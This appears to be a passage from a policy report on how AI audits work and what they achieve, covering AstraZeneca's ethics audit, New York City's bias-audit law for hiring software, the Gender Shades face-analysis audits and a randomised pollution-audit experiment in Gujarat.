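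The auditor also had trouble assessing systems from outside suppliers. AstraZeneca's principles called for inclusive data, so the auditor asked how teams had collected and cleaned the data behind their systems. Asked about a system from an external partner, one employee answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." If a company's rules apply only to systems it builds itself, a team can avoid them by outsourcing a risky project. Mökander and Floridi therefore want companies to include ethical criteria in purchasing and in contracts with research partners. The AI Act will help only partly, because the buyer of a high-risk system gets instructions for use but not the full technical documentation.

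### Communication and the effect of an approaching audit

AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles, consulting employees and outside experts, and another year to spread them through the business. During the audit, employees in some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document. They already received many messages about other governance initiatives, so messages about this one were easy to miss. Mökander and Floridi found that communication worked best when senior executives supported it, it related to people's daily tasks, and it explained why the new procedures did not duplicate old ones.

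The approaching audit helped by prompting managers to start discussing the principles with their teams and by giving business areas a reason to set up procedures they could show the auditor. AstraZeneca's managers apparently used the advance notice to start work they were already supposed to do, unlike PIP's staff, who had used notice of inspections to hide industrial silicone. Several interviewees still worried that the company was focusing too much on the audit itself. Procedures that teams set up for an auditor may not last long after the auditor leaves, and the study ended too soon to show whether these did.

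### Measuring the results

The auditor assessed whether teams followed good practice in software development and had suitable safeguards. It asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. According to the researchers, the audit was most productive when the auditor and AstraZeneca's experts argued about how to measure a particular model. Mökander and Floridi conclude that such measures serve mainly to start discussions and inform design choices, rather than to decide whether a system is ethical.

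This may be good advice for developers, but it gives the company no way to tell whether the audit worked. A team can have a good discussion about fairness and then release the model unchanged. The researchers do not report which systems AstraZeneca changed, if any, or by how much. They explicitly chose to study the difficulties of auditing rather than its effects on AI systems.

The case shows that a large company can complete such an audit at a tolerable cost, and it identifies obstacles that other companies can prepare for. It cannot show that the audit prevented any harm, because nobody measured errors, complaints or discrimination before and after it, or compared the results with those of a similar company or division that had not been audited. AstraZeneca's decentralised structure made the audit harder but would have made a comparison fairly easy. The company could have randomly chosen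 which business areas to audit first, then compared their systems with those of the areas still waiting.

Mökander's thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), which grew out of this work, concludes that well-designed audits help organisations "identify and mitigate" some ethical risks. The AstraZeneca case is better evidence that audits identify risks than that they mitigate them. Mökander also warns that, without agreed practices, calling a system audited can do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security.

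### Interviews with 34 auditors

AstraZeneca may not be typical. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) contacted 100 people who audit AI or coordinate such audits, and interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022. The interviewees worked for 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five audited their own systems.

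Process audits like AstraZeneca's are common. Ten of the organisations audited governance, five audited algorithms, and four sold software for testing. Only four audited both governance and algorithms. Most interviewees said companies wanted audits mainly because of regulation, and they mentioned the AI Act more than any other law. The second reason was reputation.

Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some were surprised to be asked for one. Others counted a finished report or a change in the client's culture as success. A few had better evidence. One described removing 20 inputs from a client's model and reducing the difference in its outcomes between groups, but gave no figures for the reduction. The AstraZeneca study has no measured effect of this kind on a system. When fairness conflicted with performance, auditors let the client choose the threshold.

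Auditors spent most of their time with data scientists, risk managers and other staff, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. An auditor reviewing a hiring program might therefore interview everyone involved except the applicants the program rejected. Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all the reports were for internal readers, so outsiders cannot tell how often audits find serious problems or whether clients fix them.

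Clients were also often unprepared. Like AstraZeneca, many had no complete list of their models, and some could not find the data or the people who had made the original decisions. One auditor returned to check on several systems and found that the companies no longer used them.

Schiff and colleagues relied on what auditors said about their own work and did not check it against audit files, and two-thirds of the people they contacted did not take part. The auditors' admissions about missing measures and reports are still fairly believable, because auditors have a commercial interest in making their services sound effective. The interviews took place two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and some of these practices may have improved since.

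### Company assessments since 2025

The most detailed recent company case suggests that the organisational problems, at least, have persisted. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment of AI governance, carried out from June 2024 to May 2025, at a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other sectors. The paper does not name the company, but five of its nine authors work for the luxury group LVMH and the other four for Stanford University.

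AstraZeneca chose which systems to assess, giving priority to widely used or high-risk ones, such as those that recommend products or forecast sales. The audit team examined nine subjects, including fairness, privacy and accountability, through interviews, written answers and documents. It had no direct access to code or data and did not test any system's performance or fairness.

The group had a charter of AI principles, but its business units interpreted it differently. Some included fairness measures when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. Teams did not know which measures mattered for their system. There was often no single route for reporting a high-risk project, and units did not reliably hear about each other's mistakes. AstraZeneca had struggled with similar problems three years earlier.

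Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest shared minimum standards, central tools and advice, and local responsibility for applying them, but they did not test whether this arrangement works better. They also advise presenting an assessment as a learning exercise rather than an audit, because people become defensive when they feel judged. This probably does produce franker answers, but a regulator or a notified body could hardly present its assessments that way.

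Two other projects looked more closely at the AI systems themselves. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combined interviews about the development process with an examination of data, models and test results. They tried their method on a large company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then asked six experts about the method. They report early evidence that it finds problems specific to each system. However, they were testing their own method, and they assume, without trying to prove it, that a better process leads to a better system.

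In 2025, Singapore took almost the opposite approach to AstraZeneca. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which outside specialists tested generative AI applications that companies were using or about to use. The pilot's rules required technical tests and excluded checks of process compliance. The foundation, which belongs to a government agency, matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Automated tools are therefore unlikely to remove the shortage of qualified assessors soon.

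Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found progress since 2019. Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts or follow a public scandal, but in studies published after 2023 many practitioners described established procedures. In a small number of studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments.

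## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish the figures. AstraZeneca, by contrast, commissioned its audit voluntarily and did not have to publish the results. The law is relevant to the AI Act because the Act classes the same kind of software as high-risk. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and has more than three years of experience with compulsory audits, while no European provider has yet had to carry out a conformity assessment under the Act.

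### Duties of employers and auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in an FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess applicants or candidates for promotion, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

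Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. An employer that chooses whom to interview by giving the program's score a weight of 60% and work experience 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses the weights does not, although the program may treat its applicants the same way.

An employer covered by the law must make sure that an auditor has tested the tool within the past year. It must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. The city requires instructions for requesting an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, but it does not require employers to let applicants opt out, although the law firm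 DLA Piper describes a right to do so in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer normally hires the auditor, so the auditor has much the same reason to please its client as a notified body does. The vendor has no duty under the law, though it may commission an audit that its customers can use. The paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

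### Selection rates and impact ratios

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects, for example by moving them on to an interview. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate in any group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

For tools that give scores, auditors use the scoring rate instead, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. With either rate, a ratio of 1 means the group does as well as the most successful group. Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The table uses 1,000 invented applicants and, to keep it short, only two racial groups.

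| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 176 | 35.2% | 0.88 |
| White | 600 | 240 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 136 | 34% | 0.85 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.70 |

The ratios for women and for Black applicants look fairly harmless. Only the combined categories reveal that the whole difference comes from Black women.

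Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 does not set this or any other minimum ratio. The employer in the example must publish the 0.70, but the law allows it to keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio does not depend on who is qualified. This makes the test easy to run, but a tool that picked people at random would also get ratios close to 1 in a large sample. The earlier hiring program with equal error rates, which selected 45% of one group and 31% of the other, would get 0.69. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that a ratio for the tool alone cannot show who eventually got the job, since interviews and managers' decisions come later.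 They are correct, although their company, Eticas.ai, sells software for these and more extensive audits and so would benefit from stricter rules.

### How the choice of data changes the ratio

If 18 Native Americans also apply and the tool selects three of them, their impact ratio is 0.42. If it selects seven, the ratio is 0.97, so four decisions can turn an alarming result into an unremarkable one. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which stops readers from drawing conclusions from such small numbers.

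A percentage is a poor threshold for this purpose because the size of the data set determines which groups an auditor may drop. An auditor may drop a group of 9,000 from a data set of 500,000 applicants, though 9,000 people are more than enough for a reliable calculation, but has to include a group of four in a data set of 200. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say the rule systematically excludes Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of two or more races, among others. Their census figures support this for Native Americans, who make up about 0.2% of the city's population. But people of two or more races make up over 3%, and would fall below the threshold only when the auditor splits them by sex.

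Missing answers can also change the ratio. Suppose 100 of the 500 women in the table do not state their sex, and the tool selected 16 of them. Among the other 400 it selected 160, or 40%, so the published ratio for women rises from 0.88 to 1.00. The summary must give the number of people in the unknown category, but that number does not show how many of them the tool selected. DCWP forbids auditors to infer people's sex or ethnicity. If there is too little historical data, auditors may use data from other employers or test data, for which the department has set no requirements.

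Pooling data from several employers can hide a difference or create one, as these invented figures show.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 720 of 1,800 | 720 of 1,800 | 1.00 |
| A and B together | 820 of 2,000 | 780 of 2,000 | 0.95 |
| Employer C | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Employer D | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 1.00 |
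| C and D together | 420 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.43 |

Employer A may publish the pooled 0.95 if it contributed its own data, and applicants would not see the 0.60. Employers C and D each treat men and women alike, but their pooled result shows a large disparity against women because most of the women applied to D, which selects far fewer of its applicants. The city does not require employers in a pool to be hiring for similar jobs.

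The law also doesn't limit the period or region the data come from, although the audit summary should explain any restriction. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the population breakdowns in some published audits that the data came from outside New York. They recommend using only data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

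Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined how employers had responded a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

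Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The researchers sampled from a pool that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, so the share of all the city's employers that had posted audits may well be lower than 5%.

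The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it does not use such a tool, or because it has decided that its tool does not substantially assist its decisions. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and chosen not to publish the result. Some of these explanations are lawful and some are not, but the public lacks the information to establish whether an employer has complied, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

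Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. One company said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. This is one of the few reported changes in an employer's behaviour, and it is unclear whether applicants benefited, since human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require audits of them.

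The published results were surprisingly good. Some employers had posted the same report, so there were only 13 different ones. These contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. Auditors had omitted further ratios under the 2% rule, about a fifth of the total, and most of these concerned Indigenous groups. In a companion study, however, people who worked in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They could not prove that employers were publishing selectively, and the tools may have been fair, but the evidence fits selective publication well.

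Employers have a reason to do so. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing a low ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. The risk from federal regulators may have declined since. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law that covers practices with discriminatory effects, which is enforced by the federal agency Burrows used to chair. Private lawsuits remain possible, so employers still have some reason for caution.

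The law was also meant to help job seekers decide where to apply. The students, who had been trained for the task, often found no report after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained enough for an applicant to make an informed choice. An applicant who avoids a tool because of its ratio would also need to know how biased the alternative is.

### What auditors said about their work

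The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the law with the American institute Data & Society between June 2023 and January 2024. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) sets out lessons for legislators.

The calculations were easy, but auditors struggled to get the data. Many employers did not record applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some took this as proof that they could not be biased. Vendors often held the data auditors needed and were not always willing to share it. One former auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the city prohibits. One employer had no data on sex and assumed that women made up half of the applicants and half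 of those selected, which makes the impact ratio 1 whatever the tool does.

The interviewees also differed in how they understood the auditor's role. Some only prepared clients for an audit, some did the audit, some also advised clients on how to improve the result, and others certified audits. Advice can be the most useful part of an audit, but an auditor who recommends changes and returns a year later to test them is partly judging their own work.

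The accounts of unpublished audits come from these interviews too. One interviewee who had worked for a vendor said, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight." Other clients were waiting to see whether the city would fine anyone.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. It compares about 20 published audits with roughly 200,000 employers in the city, which is unfair because many of those employers are small and nobody knows how many use such tools. Its evidence on data and incentives is more convincing, although it comes from a small group of people describing their own work. The group also reported some benefits, saying that the law gave auditors a standard test and that some companies adopted wider practices for responsible AI that they might otherwise have ignored.

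### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, state auditors interviewed officials, read DCWP's policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services. They also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits.

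The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps partly because many calls never reached it. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls did not reach the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

When state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, while the city had found one case of non-compliance. The potential violations involved the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and method, and the way employers posted the results. Nobody has confirmed them, and several may involve the same company, but the difference is still too large to explain by strictness alone. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither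 could find an employer that used a tool without any audit.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first claim is weak because the department had barely looked for violations. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the complaint process, train staff, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers repeat their audits every year. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to look fully into the potential violations the state had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it did, which would mean the department chose to rely on complaints.

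### Changes in 2026

The duties under Local Law 144 have not changed. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but does not amend the bias audit rules.

The department that enforces the law has changed more. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. In a speech in the autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises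 companies to list their hiring tools, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions. The city does not appear to have announced any fine or settlement under Local Law 144 in 2026, so it is too early to say whether employers are more likely to be penalised than before.

### Comparison with the AI Act

The table compares the New York law with the Act's rules for hiring software.

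| | Local Law 144 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly responsible | Employer that uses the tool | Provider that develops it |
| Who does the check | Independent auditor | Provider itself |
| When | Every year | Before the first sale and after a substantial modification |
| What they measure | Impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and both combined | Measures chosen by the provider, for discrimination and for accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity |
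| Pass mark | None | The system must comply, but the provider sets most of the limits |
| What they publish | Rates and ratios, on the employer's website | Declaration, instructions and a short description, in an EU database |
| Who enforces | One city department | National market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

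Of the lessons from New York, the failure of complaints as a source of evidence applies most directly to the EU, because rejected applicants there know just as little about employers' software. European authorities will have much stronger powers, but the Comptroller's audit shows that an authority can have the documents and still miss most of the problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems, running each one together with its developers and auditors to check that the data are genuine. European authorities could inspect a sample of hiring systems in the same way.

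The Act leaves employers less room than New York's law does to decide whether it applies to them, because a hiring program that profiles applicants is always high-risk. The EU database will also save researchers from searching hundreds of websites. But a provider that wrongly believes its software falls outside Annex III altogether will not appear in the database, and outsiders will still struggle to tell it from one that has nothing to register.

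The shortage of demographic data will probably be worse in Europe because the law limits the use of data about ethnic origin. Data may also need to flow in the opposite direction between companies. In New York, the employer is responsible but often depends on the vendor for data, whereas in Europe the responsible party is the provider, which has the model but depends on employers to find out what happens to applicants after the sale.

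Employers' fear of publishing a ratio below 0.8 is less relevant to the EU AI Act, because it comes partly from the risk of litigation in the United States and the Act does not require providers to publish selection rates. That fear would become more relevant if the EU created a public platform for fairness audits. Legislators would then have to make withholding a bad result riskier than publishing it, for example by requiring auditors to send every report to the authority as well as to the client.

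New York's fixed formula is worth copying, with tighter rules on data. It let researchers compare 386 results from different auditors, which would be impossible if each provider had chosen its own measure. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has since analysed the published audits separately. A European standard could define one or two measures that every provider of hiring software must report, even if nobody agrees on a pass mark. It should require separate results for each employer with enough applicants, and set the threshold for small groups as a number of people.

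New York already requires independent auditors, but they have had no power to make employers collect the right data, publish a bad result or stop using a biased tool. If outside audits replaced internal control in Europe, the assessors would need those powers, or an authority willing to use them on their behalf.

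## Measured effects of audits on face-analysis firms and Indian factories

Employers in New York have published hundreds of impact ratios, but these don't show whether the audits made any hiring program fairer. That would require measurements from before and after the audit, and similar unaudited programs for comparison. Researchers rarely have all three, because companies keep most audit reports confidential, companies that volunteer for an audit might have improved anyway, and a law that applies to every company on the same day leaves no comparison group.

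Two studies come closer than most to measuring the effects of audits. In one, researchers in the United States published the error rates of face-analysis software and later retested it. In the other, economists ran a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India. The Indian experiment did not involve AI, but it provides much stronger evidence.

### The Gender Shades audit

In the spring of 2017, for *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified the person in a photograph as male or female. Developers could rent these programs online, so the researchers could test them as ordinary customers, without the companies' consent.

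Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of one that a US government agency had released. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers classed the first three as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified.

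| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs correctly classified 88% to 94% of all the faces, but darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set and at least 61% of each program's errors. Bad photographs do not fully explain this disparity, because the South African pictures were consistent in lighting and pose, and every mistake Microsoft's program made on them was about a darker-skinned woman.

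### The same test a year later

In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. They published the names in February 2018, and The New York Times reported the results. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the first notice, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ after 190 days.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the small American company Kairos.

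| | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, 2018 | All errors, 2017 | All errors, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

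The three named companies improved most where the audit had found the most errors. Error rates fell by 10 to 19 percentage points for women but by at most about 5 points for men. They fell by 12 to 14 points for darker faces but by at most about 4 points for lighter ones. The programs had made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men to begin with. All these figures are out of date, since IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020 and the other programs have changed many times.

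IBM had also run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only the faces about which its program was more than 99% confident. That figure is legitimate if customers discard every less confident answer, but a customer who didn't know about the threshold would expect a far more accurate program than IBM was selling.

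### Why the comparison is not proof

The timing and size of the improvements suggest that the audit caused at least part of them. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, an IBM executive said the company's new model was much more balanced on the benchmark Buolamwini had used.

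The main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's program had been wrong about half of the darker-skinned women that year, no better than chance, its error rate for them would have fallen by almost 19 percentage points by 2018 without Amazon being in the audit, slightly more than IBM's did. Raji and Buolamwini can show that the companies outside the audit had worse programs in 2018, but not that those programs had improved any less.

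The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They had picked the first three partly for their market share. They added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, and Amazon because police forces were using its software. Kairos had therefore read the audit and may have acted on it, which would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

IBM might have improved its software anyway. According to Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks you're a man*, IBM said it had already been working for nine months to make the software more accurate. If so, it began well before the researchers contacted it, although the prospect of bad publicity may have sped up the work.

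Amazon's later results strengthen the case that audits have an effect. Amazon released a new version of its software after *Actionable Auditing* named the company. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested that version in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was 0.5 points, compared with 31.4 points in the earlier test. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, still had a gap of 19.1 points. The two Amazon figures are not strictly comparable because the photographs were different, but coincidence is unlikely to explain why four companies all greatly narrowed their gaps soon after the gaps were published.

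### Effects beyond the tested task

Microsoft's and Amazon's programs did much worse at estimating celebrities' ages, a task that the earlier audits had not covered. Raji and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within eight years.

| | Gap between best and worst group, male or female | Gap between best and worst group, age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
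| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

The researchers suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that the auditors test. This is plausible, but nobody had measured the age gaps before 2018, so they may have been even larger before the audits. The test set is also small, with 20 people in each group and 20 photographs of each person. A program that consistently misjudges one actress's age can make up to 20 errors on her photographs alone.

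In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face-recognition programs could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Most of the industry evidently still had a problem with skin colour or ethnicity, even after Microsoft and Face++ had largely fixed their own for one task.

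The improvements may also have caused harm. To make its face data more diverse, IBM compiled Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition data set. Raji and colleagues also question whether anyone should want software that sorts people into male and female to work better, because it can harm transgender people even when most of its answers are right. An auditor who tests how well a program performs a task can easily overlook whether the program should be used for it.

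### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian experiment avoids the main problem with the face-analysis studies because the researchers randomly chose which factories to treat differently. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 a court order had required factories there with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have relevant degrees and a certificate that they renewed every two years, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose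 their certificate for a false report.

But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator hardly used them.

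The experiment covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this requirement, most of them in textiles. For 240 of them the usual system continued. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
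- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### False reports and emissions

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers re-check some factories audited under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for soot and dust from chimneys, but the engineers found 59% of the factories above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously good.

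Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limits under the usual system, while the auditors reported about 85%. Under the new system, the engineers found about 62% and the auditors reported about 67%. The gap fell from 29 percentage points to 5, or by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly for the factories in the new one, so the new system probably didn't just attract better auditors. These firms already knew how to measure pollution accurately but had been paid not to under the old system.

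About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with plausible values from almost zero to about 0.4. Giving less weight to the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

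The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases when readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they were less than one and a half times the limit. Once better audits let the regulator trust the reports, the dirtiest factories had a strong reason to clean up, but those slightly over the limit still had little to fear.

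The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They call these figures tentative.

### Which of the changes mattered

Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of central payment from that of the re-checks. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few for reliable results. The PIP case is similarly ambiguous, since TÜV Rheinland was paid by its client and also announced its visits.

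Some of the changes would probably do little on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from choosing lenient ones. Higher fees without re-checks would let auditors keep the extra money and still invent readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

There is some evidence on bonuses and re-checks, but it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, and did not jump under the usual system. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories in the usual system, perhaps because they suspected that engineers might re-check their work there too. Both findings suggest that checking auditors matters, as well as who pays them. But other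 things may have changed at the same time, so a regulator who copied only one part of the package would be taking a risk.

### Which AI audits had consequences

The face-analysis companies were responding to public criticism, and the Gujarat factories were responding to a regulator that could shut them down. Most AI audits involve neither kind of pressure. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples of audits by six other kinds of auditor. They looked for any documented consequence, from media coverage to a fine or a change in the system, and found that only a subset of the audits led to the accountability their auditors wanted.

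| Who did the audits | Consequences the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear; some media coverage, occasionally changes to the system |
| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits, changes to the system |
| Campaign groups | Successful lawsuits, temporary bans, abolition of systems |
| Government bodies | Fines, new standards |
| Law firms | Changes to systems or their abolition, disclosure of secret contracts |
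| Consulting firms | Mostly unclear or unstated |
| Companies that published an audit of themselves | Changes in practice, promises of future changes |

Most of the successes in the law firms' row came from Foxglove, a British non-profit that represents people who have been harmed. Its work helped end the use of two algorithms, one that graded school-leaving exams and one that sorted visa applications. Academic audits tended to bring about the most visible changes when they publicly named a company and then attracted journalists, campaigners or regulators.

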